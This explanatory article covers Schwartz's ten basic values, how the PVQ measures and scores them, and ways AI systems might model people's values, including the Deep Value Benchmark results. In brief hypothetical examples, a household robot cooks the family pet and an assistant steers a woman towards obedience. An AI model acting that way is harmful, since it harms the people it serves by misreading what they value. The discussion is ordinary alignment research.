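# Using Schwartz's basic values in AI systems to interpret people's behaviour and preferences

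## What are Schwartz's basic values, and how are they measured?

The theory of basic human values is an account of the broad goals that people treat as guiding principles in their lives, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992. He distinguishes ten basic values, groups them into four clusters and arranges them in a circle, with similar goals side by side and goals that tend to clash opposite each other. Social scientists use short questionnaires to measure a person's value profile, a list of scores for how important each value is to that person.

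A profile of ten numbers is easy for a computer to store and compare, which is part of the theory's appeal to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system might use a person's profile to interpret their requests, or to guess what they would want in a new situation. Much of this work relies on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training lets them converse, answer questions and judge what a passage conveys. Whether a profile is useful to a language model depends first on what Schwartz means by a value, because he uses the word more narrowly than most people do.

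### What counts as a value

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Schwartz counts security and independence as values, but not thirst, which is a bodily need, or "a preference for blue ties", which applies only to ties.

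*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), a plan for the European Social Survey that other researchers cite as 2003, adds to the definition. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, so people who value independence become agitated when something threatens it. People also use values as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. Everyone ranks some values above others, and any given act is guided by a balance among several of them. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

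A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as the train above the plane, and people can have the same preference because of quite different values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart measured values by having people choose among goals for their country. Someone who puts freedom of speech first presumably cares about open debate and tolerance, but Schwartz points out that the choice could also come from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. In his data from eleven samples in seven countries, choosing another of Inglehart's goals, fighting rising prices, seemed to express security, tradition and conformity in about a third of the samples, and power and achievement in another third. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic values from opinions on specific matters. Anyone trying to infer what users care about from what they pick faces the same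 difficulty.

Attitudes and norms are also narrower than values. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy or politician, and a norm is a shared expectation about how people should act in a given setting. A value such as honesty applies to work, sport, politics and friendship. A personality trait describes how someone tends to behave, not what they think is worth pursuing, so a timid person may value adventure. Traits and values do overlap, though. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) note in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that people who value self-direction also tend to score high on openness, one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality. In their reanalysis of earlier data, the wish to think independently accounted for all of that link, and the wish to act independently for none of it.

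### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived his list from three problems every society has to solve: meeting individuals' bodily needs, coordinating people with one another, and ensuring that groups survive. He treats values as the goals people put into words so they can deal with these problems together. He traces hedonism to bodily needs alone, tradition to the needs of groups, and conformity to both coordination and group survival, since neither is possible if people act on every impulse that might hurt others. Universalism develops only once people meet outsiders, see that groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce.

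The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first. The right-hand column shows how Schwartz and his co-authors later divided some of the ten into narrower values.

| Basic value | Goal | Higher-order value | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Undivided |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Openness to change | Thought; action |
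| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Conformity | Restraining impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Undivided |
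| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | On the border of self-enhancement and openness to change | Undivided |

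The four clusters in the third column are the higher-order values. Openness to change covers independence and readiness for new experience, and conservation covers order, self-restraint and resistance to change. Self-enhancement is the pursuit of one's own success and dominance, and self-transcendence is concern for the interests of others.

Some of the labels are narrower than they sound. Benevolence concerns people one has regular contact with, so a wish to protect strangers or forests falls under universalism. Achievement means success in the eyes of others. Schwartz and colleagues connect the private satisfaction of mastering something with self-direction, so a person who practises the piano alone for years is a poor example of achievement.

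Each value on the circle has something in common with its neighbours. Self-direction and universalism both involve trust in one's own judgement and ease with human diversity, and universalism and benevolence share a concern for others. Benevolence and tradition both involve devotion to one's own group. Tradition and conformity occupy the same slice of the circle, with tradition on the outer edge, because Schwartz thinks both involve subordinating oneself to what others expect. Security is next to them because all three involve a wish to preserve order. People who seek security and people who seek power both try to avoid uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. Power and achievement both concern esteem, and achievement and hedonism both concern satisfaction for oneself. Hedonism and stimulation both involve pleasant arousal, and stimulation is next to self-direction, which completes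 the circle.

In Schwartz's arrangement, neighbouring values are compatible because a single act can serve both. Opposite values conflict because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. For example, pursuing personal success can leave someone less able to help people in need, and accepting inherited customs can mean passing up new experiences. The two main oppositions are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both.

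Researchers test the claim by asking many people to rate the importance of many values. Ratings of compatible values should rise and fall together, and ratings of opposed values should not. Schwartz uses the correlations to plot each value as a point on a flat map, near the values it correlates with and far from the rest. He then checks whether the points fall into the predicted slices. In his 1994 article, the opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of 97 samples, although the exact order of the ten values varied more.

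Such a map describes a population, and an individual can depart from it. A person may rate both self-direction and security highly, but Schwartz's claim implies that they will often have to choose between the two. The distances on the map are also inexact. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the gaps between values may be unequal, so the value drawn directly opposite another is not necessarily the one it conflicts with most.

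The circle also implies a pattern in how other variables relate to the values. Religiosity, for example, correlates most strongly with tradition, so its correlations with the other values should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle, reaching their lowest point at hedonism. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes this as the usual pattern. Where it breaks, he suspects that several different motives are at work.

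Hedonism is on a border because it resembles the values on both sides. Like achievement, it is self-centred, and like stimulation, it involves seeking enjoyable arousal. In about two thirds of samples, hedonism comes out nearer to openness. Schwartz and colleagues' explanation is that people seek pleasure when they are relatively free of anxiety, whereas they often seek power to ward off a threat. Schwartz's 2021 essay lists hedonism among the openness values in the text but puts it on the border in a table. Anyone who computes scores for the four clusters has to decide how to treat hedonism.

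### From Rokeach's list to nineteen values

Schwartz built on the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, in whose Value Survey respondents rank two separate lists of 18 values by importance. Rokeach had gathered the 36 values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, keeping those that overlapped least. He doubted that anyone could reduce them to fewer factors. He had no theory for identifying values he might have missed, and Schwartz later judged that power and tradition were missing.

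In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) used ratings by 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany to look for a structure behind Rokeach's 36 values. Schwartz then presented the theory of ten values in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with evidence from 20 countries. By 1994 he had data from 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students.

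Schwartz changed Rokeach's list of values and also replaced ranking with rating. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 short value terms from 0 to 7, where 7 means supreme importance, and give −1 to any value they oppose. Unlike ranking, rating lets people give two values equal importance or reject a value outright. Schwartz also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, but left it out because it formed its own region on the map in only 42 percent of the samples.

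Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the boundaries between his ten values were arbitrary, because the circle of values is a continuum, like the colour wheel. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen values. They gave a new questionnaire of 57 items, three for each value, to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries, and their analyses supported the distinction among all nineteen. The researchers recruited the 2,150 adults and 3,909 university students wherever it was convenient, including in lectures, in cafeterias and through pupils' parents. Such samples can show whether people distinguish the values, but not how common each value is in a country.

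Most of the nineteen values are parts of the original ten, but two lie on borders. Face, the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, falls between power and security. Humility, the recognition of one's own insignificance, falls between conservation and self-transcendence.

Splitting a value into narrower ones can change how one interprets a person's views. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict it. A single security score would have hidden this difference and might have led a reader to think that opponents of immigration feared for their own safety.

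### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

People with little schooling find the Schwartz Value Survey hard because its items are abstract terms. Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for them. Respondents read short descriptions of other people and rate how similar each person is to them. A portrait in the women's version begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and adds that she likes to do things in her own way. It describes someone who prizes self-direction without mentioning values. The six possible answers are not like me at all (1), not like me (2), a little like me (3), somewhat like me (4), like me (5) and very much like me (6).

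Schwartz has respondents compare the portrait with themselves so that they focus on the few goals it contains. He reasons that if they compared themselves with the portrait, they would think of everything they know about themselves, fail to find most of it in the portrait and overlook a real similarity of values. He and his colleagues simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

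The main versions of the questionnaire have 21, 40 and 57 items. The shortest, which the European Social Survey uses, takes a few minutes but measures each value less reliably. Psychologists assess reliability by how consistently people answer items meant to measure the same thing, on an index where 1 is perfect consistency. Schwartz reports an average of 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-item version, 0.64 in the 40-item version and 0.77 in the 57-item version. The low figures are partly due to his choice of varied items to cover the breadth of each value, since varied items correlate less. Still, a half-point difference between a person's scores for two values on the 21-item version is weak evidence that the person ranks one above the other.

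The Schwartz Value Survey and the PVQ, which measure the same ten values, also agree only moderately. Among Israeli students who completed both, scores correlated at 0.67 for security and 0.60 for power, but only 0.44 for conformity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The obvious way to test an AI program that estimates people's values is to compare its estimates with questionnaire scores. But a program working from someone's emails is unlikely to match the PVQ on conformity much better than Schwartz's own earlier survey does.

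Another worry is that people claim to hold values they do not. Schwartz cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves in a good light was unrelated to their tendency to call values important. He also lists behaviours, from voting to choosing a medical specialty, that correlate with people's value scores as he predicted.

### Scoring one person

Mara is an invented respondent. Each of her raw scores is the average of her answers to the items for one value. For example, if she answers 5 and 6 on the two self-direction items, her raw score for self-direction is 5.5.

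| Basic value | Mara's raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 5 | +1 |
| Security | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Stimulation | 4 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 0 |
| Achievement | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Conformity | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Tradition | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Power | 2 | −2 |

Mara's ten raw scores add up to 40, so their mean is 4. Subtracting 4 from each gives her centred scores, which show how much each value matters to her relative to her other values.

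This step is needed because people use rating scales differently. Some say that nearly every portrait is like them, while others keep to the middle of the scale. A second woman might have the same raw security score as Mara, 4.5, but a mean rating of 5.2. After centring, Mara scores +0.5 and the other woman −0.7, so security ranks above average among Mara's values and below average among the other woman's. Schwartz considers this correction critical for comparing people because he thinks that trade-offs between values guide attitudes and behaviour, and these trade-offs depend on how important each value is relative to the others.

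The official scoring key centres scores on the mean of a person's answers to all the items, which can differ slightly from the mean of the ten value scores. The 21-item version has three items for universalism and two for every other value. Mara's mean over all 21 answers is 85 divided by 21, or about 4.05, so centring on it would lower each of her centred scores by 0.05. Using 4 keeps her figures round. *R/pvq40.R*, a scoring script for the 40-item version, centres the scores unless the user switches the correction off. In studies of whole groups, researchers more often leave the scores uncentred and control for each person's mean in the statistical analysis. That method needs many respondents, so a system trying to understand a single user can't use it.

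Centred scores are easy to misread. Zero is Mara's own average, and her zero for stimulation comes from a raw score of 4, "somewhat like me", so she is not indifferent to novelty. Her −0.5 for achievement comes from a raw 3.5, so a negative score does not mean that she opposes the value. Power is the only value on which her average answer is as low as "not like me". Four of the six answer options express some degree of likeness, because Schwartz found in pretests that people use that end of the scale more. Centred scores also add up to zero, so when a person gives one value more weight, her scores for the others fall, even if their importance to her has not changed.

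Averaging the centred scores within each cluster gives Mara +1.25 for self-transcendence, +0.75 for openness to change, −0.5 for conservation and −1.25 for self-enhancement, with hedonism left out. If hedonism counts towards openness, that score falls to +0.5. This summary is convenient but omits differences within each cluster. A program given only the four cluster scores would predict that Mara values new experience more than safety, but her security score is half a point higher than her stimulation score. Her tradition score of −1.5 lowers the conservation average.

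To compare an estimated profile with a measured one, researchers can use a rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. It ranges from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. Centring one person's scores doesn't change the correlation, because subtracting the same number from every score preserves their order. Suppose a program orders Mara's ten values correctly except that it swaps universalism and tradition. Eight values are still in the right place, but the rank correlation drops to 0.56. If it had instead swapped tradition and power, her two lowest values, the correlation would have been 0.99.

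## Why would an AI system model a person's values as well as their preferences?

Developers usually teach AI systems what people want through preferences. They show someone two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the system to give more answers like the preferred one. Shops and streaming services similarly infer preferences from purchases and clicks. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Of these papers, 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79 percent neither defined nor described values.

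Preferences are easy to collect and often sufficient. If someone plays only jazz, a music service can recommend more of it without knowing why they like it. The argument for also modelling values is that they can help with choices the person has not yet faced.

### From old choices to new ones

A record of someone's choices covers only situations that have already come up. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, points out that the preferences people reveal through their behaviour therefore provide little information about rare cases such as emergencies, which may matter a great deal morally.

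Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference ranks options without recording the reasons for the ranking. In their account, people construct preferences out of reasons and values. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as how helpful or how honest each one is, then weighs these judgements against each other, as far as they are comparable, and decides. A system that models these standards can repeat the process for options the person has never seen.

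*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a recommendation that goes wrong when an assistant knows a person's preferences but not the value behind them. A patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if it means waiting longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has learned only that the patient chooses family doctors will recommend another one, even one who communicates badly. If it understood that the patient wants to make their own decisions, it would recommend a good communicator from any specialty. Of Schwartz's values, self-direction is the closest to this wish.

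A short list of values should also reduce the evidence a system needs. If a person answers either-or questions with perfect consistency, each answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so ranking 100 options can take at least 525 questions, and every new option requires more. Ten values have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 22 well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. Real people are less consistent, but ranking ten values still takes far fewer questions than ranking 100 options.

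To infer a person's preferences from their values, a system needs to know which values each option serves. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call Schwartz's theory a good starting point but think his values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory because it brings the community jobs, and another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both appeal to self-transcendence, so a system that knew only how highly each person rated that value could not tell which of them would defend the factory.

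A person's past choices are sometimes a better guide to what they want than their values are. Suppose that Mara, the invented respondent with a high score for universalism, always flies because trains make her sick. A system working from her value profile might recommend the train because it pollutes less, while a system that repeated her past choices would correctly book a flight. The profile misses her reason for flying because lists of basic values don't include physical conditions such as motion sickness.

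Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared the two kinds of evidence using datasets in which people had judged hate speech, moral questions, political opinions and similar material. One language model used some of each person's ratings to write a description of that person's values. Another then predicted the person's remaining ratings from either the description or the earlier ratings themselves. The earlier ratings generally worked better, but the best descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the ratings' usable information in each of the four large datasets. Usable information is the improvement in prediction over knowing nothing about the person.

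Ten Schwartz scores might preserve much less information than these descriptions, which were free text and could mention whatever seemed relevant to the task. However, the new ratings were of the same kind as the old ones, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar situations, where values are supposed to help most. A sensible system would keep both the record of past choices and the value profile, using the record for familiar choices and the profile for unfamiliar ones.

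### The Deep Value Benchmark

When a person's past choices fit two explanations, a language model has to use one of them to predict the next choice. Ashkinaze and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether models base their predictions on the person's values or on some surface feature of the options.

Six of the study's eleven values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including fidelity, justice and not harming others. The other five are Schwartz's security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. The surface features came in 20 pairs, such as formal and informal address. Crowdworkers had rated these pairs as shallow and widely applicable, with neither side clearly better.

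The model is given 5, 20 or 40 of one user's choices between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that promotes universalism and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The value and the style explain these choices equally well. The test question then swaps the styles, so the universalist assistant is informal and the justice assistant is formal. If the model predicts that the user will pick the informal universalist, it has based its prediction on the value. Its score is the proportion of such predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

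The researchers created 400 combinations of values and features across eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law. They asked each model 12,000 questions, ten for each combination and each number of examples. In further experiments, they told the models to reason step by step before answering, or explicitly told them to follow the underlying value.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
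|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Under the standard prompt, the models followed the value in only 30 percent of their predictions. Extra examples made almost no difference, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one in three of five comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall score to 0.25, apparently because the models' explanations kept mentioning surface features. Explicit instructions raised it only to 0.33. Models did best with two of Schwartz's values, tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42), and worst with fidelity and self-improvement.

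The models seem to have trouble working out which value lies behind a series of choices. They were good at matching values to options when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values were involved. In a similar task, people correctly predicted the user's choice 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so this is not a human score on the benchmark itself.

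Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that current models mostly generalise shallow preferences, that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and that assistants acting for people could make serious mistakes as a result. They also acknowledge that they tested a worst case. In ordinary life, values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly, and a person may care about the surface feature itself. Nothing in the examples shows that the user cares more about universalism than about formal writing, so a low score is better evidence of a model's habits than of a logical error. They therefore suggest that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

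All nine models came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for their successors. The models seldom inferred a user's values on their own, which is a reason to give a system that information explicitly. But the researchers did not test whether a full value profile would improve the predictions.

### Starting from a theory of motivation

Many sets of values can explain the same behaviour, so a system that learns by watching people has to begin with some idea of what they might want. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose basing these initial assumptions on the science of motivation. A system with better initial assumptions should need fewer examples, and so do less damage while it learns. Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that cooks the family's pet for dinner because it knows the pet is nutritious but not that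 the family loves it.

Sarma and Hay start from affective neuroscience, the study of how emotions arise in the brain. Researchers in this field have identified seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay suggest that human values consist of these mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural development. An AI system would start with the mammalian values and refine its model by observing people and studying their literature and films.

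An example from negotiation theory shows why underlying motives matter. Two friends are choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first likes spicy food and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. A taste for noodles is too specific to be one of Schwartz's basic values, but as in the example about the doctors, knowing the reason behind a choice leads to an option that the choice alone would not suggest.

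Sarma and Hay propose research rather than report an experiment. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), presents the idea that human values are fundamentally grounded in emotions only as a possibility. The seven emotional systems also do not closely match the reasons people give for what they do. Care resembles Schwartz's value of benevolence, but tradition and universalism have no obvious counterpart, so the machine would have to learn them from culture.

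Schwartz's theory could fill the same role with values that people recognise in themselves. The value circle would also let a system learn about several values at once. For example, evidence that someone values tradition makes it less likely that they value hedonism. Individuals can depart from this pattern, so the system should treat it as a starting assumption and drop it when a person's own answers contradict it.

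### Are there fixed values to learn?

Sceptics object that people have no fixed values for a machine to discover. On this view, calling someone kind is a convenient summary of how they have behaved, and it may stop being accurate as soon as their circumstances change. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk and had them pass a man who seemed to need help. About 63 percent of the students with time to spare offered help, but only about 10 percent of those in a hurry did. Measuring how much each student valued helping others would have missed the main influence on their behaviour, which was how much time they had.

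Smart and colleagues make a related criticism of Schwartz's theory, which they describe as individualistic. They object to the idea that values are universal and stay largely fixed in adulthood. They think values vary with the cultural circumstances in which people act on them, so the same word may refer to quite different commitments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with the sceptics that people construct their preferences, but hold that people do so from reasons and values. If so, a person's choices can change while their values stay much the same. The hurried students may have cared about strangers as much as the others did, but also about keeping a promise to be on time. A value profile can be useful even if values don't dictate behaviour, provided that they are stable enough to improve predictions, which researchers would need to measure.

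The sceptics' argument is a reason not to treat a profile as permanent. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty and transparency but follows a manager's instructions to withhold information from a client during negotiations. A system that revised the employee's profile after every act would conclude that honesty no longer mattered to them, while one that never revised it would miss a real change in their values. Tzeng and Dignum therefore argue that systems should reason about values over long periods and allow for temporary compromises.

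### What a person values and what a system should do

Even a perfect profile would not settle how a system ought to act. Gabriel uses the philosophical distinction between facts and values to argue that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Learning from human choices is therefore not enough to make an AI system ethical. Someone still has to decide whose choices it should learn from and whether to exclude people who behave badly.

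Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system might aim to do. It could follow a person's instructions, carry out their intentions, or satisfy the preferences that their behaviour reveals. It could also satisfy the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, serve their interests, or do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Gabriel calls this last aim alignment with values, but he means moral standards for the system's conduct, whereas Schwartz uses "values" to mean the goals that people hold.

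Following revealed preferences can go wrong because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. They may also have learned to want little because they have never had much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats these concerns and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient basis for alignment.

Value profiles have the same weaknesses. A manager who values power may want help intimidating the staff. The profile would help a system understand the request, but it would not justify granting it. A woman whose family has always punished disagreement may score high on conformity. An assistant that steered her towards obedience would match her profile but might harm her.

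Schwartz's theory describes which goals people hold and how those goals relate to one another. It does not rank benevolence above power or determine when a system should refuse a request. To answer such questions, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards that suit a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant, and want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards.

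## How can human values be represented inside an AI system?

Tzeng and Dignum distinguish explicit methods of representing values, in which developers write the values down as formulas or logical rules, from implicit methods, in which a system learns patterns from data and nobody specifies the values. People can inspect and correct an explicit representation, but it contains only what its designers thought to include. A language model learns far more about values than anyone could list, but in a form that is much harder to read.

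### Ten weights

The simplest explicit representation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with one number for each basic value. Mara's value profile is an example. Researchers sometimes build these vectors from surveys designed for other purposes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used votes from five language models to match each question in the World Values Survey to the Schwartz values it concerns. A respondent's score for a value is the average of their answers to the questions matched to it. Schwartz's warning against inferring basic values from opinions on specific matters applies to these scores too.

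To compare options, a program can multiply the weight of each value by the effect an option would have on it, and add up the results:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀

Here w is the importance of a value to the person, and e is the option's effect on that value, from −1 for serious harm to +1 for a large benefit. Suppose Mara has two job offers. Job A is a senior management post with a fairly safe contract and little freedom. Job B is at a small community centre, where she would look after people she knows and organise her own work, but on a temporary contract. Her centred scores are the weights w.

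| Basic value | Mara's weight | Effect of job A | Points for job A | Effect of job B | Points for job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −2 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Self-direction | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Benevolence | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Total | | | −3 | | +2.5 |

The program would recommend job B. Mara can see how it reached that answer, and she can change the number if a temporary contract would worry her more than the table implies.

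Using centred scores as weights causes a problem, however. Suppose job B also came with a prize for outstanding work, worth +1 for achievement. Its total would fall from 2.5 to 2, as if Mara wanted to avoid success, although her raw score of 3.5 shows that she cares about it to some extent. With raw scores as weights, the prize would add 3.5 points. But raw scores favour options that promote many values. Even without the prize, job A would get 5 points and job B 6.5, a gap of 1.5 points instead of 5.5. The right weights depend on which score means that a person is indifferent to a value, and the PVQ doesn't measure that. Someone who answers "not like me" to a portrait of a power-seeker may dislike power or be indifferent to it.

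*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) uses a weighted sum to guide characters in a simulated world. The ten weights add up to 1, and the program revises them as it observes what a character does. An action's effect on each value ranges only from 0 to 1, so an action that endangers security scores the same zero as one unrelated to security. A separate multiplier lowers the total for actions that violate core values, but it doesn't record which value the action violated. In Mara's case, the formula could lower job B's total score but could not show that the contract was the problem.

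Any weighted sum also allows a large gain on one value to make up for a loss on another. To represent a person who would never take a job that involved lying, whatever the salary, the system needs a rule that excludes such jobs. The sum's accuracy also depends on the estimated effects, which two people may judge differently, as in Tzeng and Dignum's example of the polluting factory.

### Positions on a circle

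A list of weights contains no information about how the values relate to one another. To add it, a designer can give each value an angle on Schwartz's circle and use the cosine of the angle between two values as a measure of their compatibility:

compatibility of values i and j = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The cosine of the angle between two values measures their compatibility. It is 1 for values in the same direction, 0 for values at a right angle and −1 for opposites. If the ten values are spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart, neighbours such as universalism and benevolence have a compatibility of 0.81, values two steps apart have 0.31, and opposites such as universalism and power have −1. Ten angles therefore replace 45 separate numbers, one for each pair of values. The even spacing simplifies Schwartz's circle.

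A person can also have a position on the circle. Subtracting Mara's score for self-enhancement from her score for self-transcendence gives 1.25 − (−1.25) = 2.5. Subtracting her score for conservation from her score for openness to change gives 0.75 − (−0.5) = 1.25. These two numbers place her between self-transcendence and openness, closer to self-transcendence. They make it easy to plot many people on one map, but like the cluster scores, they don't show that she scores above average for security and very low for tradition.

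The loss is clear when a program rebuilds Mara's profile from the two numbers. On an evenly spaced circle, her position is 27 degrees from the middle of self-transcendence, on the side of openness. If her score for each value depends on the cosine of its angular distance from that position, the program correctly identifies universalism, self-direction and benevolence as her top three values and power as her lowest. But it ranks security ninth of ten, below tradition, when it is fourth in her original profile. An assistant that relied on this reconstruction would tell her not to worry about the temporary contract.

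In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum turn Schwartz's circle of values into rules for simulated people. Each value has an importance from 0 to 100. In the version they prefer, neighbouring values can differ by at most 20 points and values two steps apart by at most 40. Two opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110, unless the designer leaves one of them out. Someone with 70 for universalism must therefore have between 20 and 40 for its opposite, power.

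The simulation's rules don't allow a person with Mara's scores. Stretching her raw scores to a scale from 0 to 100 gives her 90 for self-direction and 70 for security, and their total of 160 is too high for opposite values. Her power score becomes 20, which is 50 points below security and too large a gap for neighbouring values. Yet it isn't strange to want both freedom and a steady income, and the rules exclude Mara only because they apply a tendency across a population as a limit on each person in it.

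In *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019), whether two values conform or conflict depends on the action someone carries out. Two values are inherently in conflict only if they always conflict. By this definition, self-direction and security may conflict for someone thinking of going freelance, but not for a professor who has a permanent post and can choose what to research.

### Does the circle hold within one person?

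Schwartz's map describes a population. Psychologists can test whether it also describes how one person's values fit together by using unfolding, a method that places people and values on the same map. Each person should be close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. The method does not assume that the values form a circle, so if a circle emerges, that is evidence for the theory. The method also shows how well the map fits each person's ratings.

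*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that the values of individual adults resemble Schwartz's circle. The study itself followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from seven cultures. Some fitted the circle much better than others. Those who fitted it badly, for instance because they rated neighbouring values very differently, changed their values more over the following surveys. This link between poor fit and later change was stronger when the researchers compared each participant with the typical pattern in their own sample than when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle.

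Daniel and colleagues suggest that conflicting goals are hard to live with and push people towards change. Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern, because random ratings fit the circle badly and are likely to differ next time. Adults' values change much less than children's, so an adult like Mara may keep an unusual combination for decades. There is no reason for a system to predict that she will drift towards the standard pattern.

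Schwartz explains the circular arrangement of values by saying that people experience conflicts between values when they act. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* by asking 374 people about the values behind 13,873 everyday acts, shortly after they happened. The circle appeared in acts that people had chosen freely but not in the others. An assistant therefore has little basis for using the circle to interpret the behaviour of someone carrying out a manager's orders.

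The later paper *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) separates two questions that researchers often merge: whether people who rate a value highly also rate its neighbours on the circle highly, and whether one person's values rise and fall together from moment to moment. Every version of the circle, across both general priorities and everyday acts, partly matched Schwartz's. This supports using the circle as a starting assumption, which researchers have also tested in text classifiers, but not as a fixed limit like those in the simulation.

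### From a value to something a computer can check

A program that represents values as weights or angles still needs a definition of what fairness or benevolence requires in a particular case. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) points out that guidelines for AI often describe values so loosely that developers have to interpret them. Different developers may interpret them differently. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) makes the interpretation explicit with a tree that divides a value into narrower concepts until it reaches properties that a computer can check.

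One example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as a balance between giving and receiving help, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help but never offered any. In a community supporting older people, the older members mostly needed help and did not volunteer, so fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

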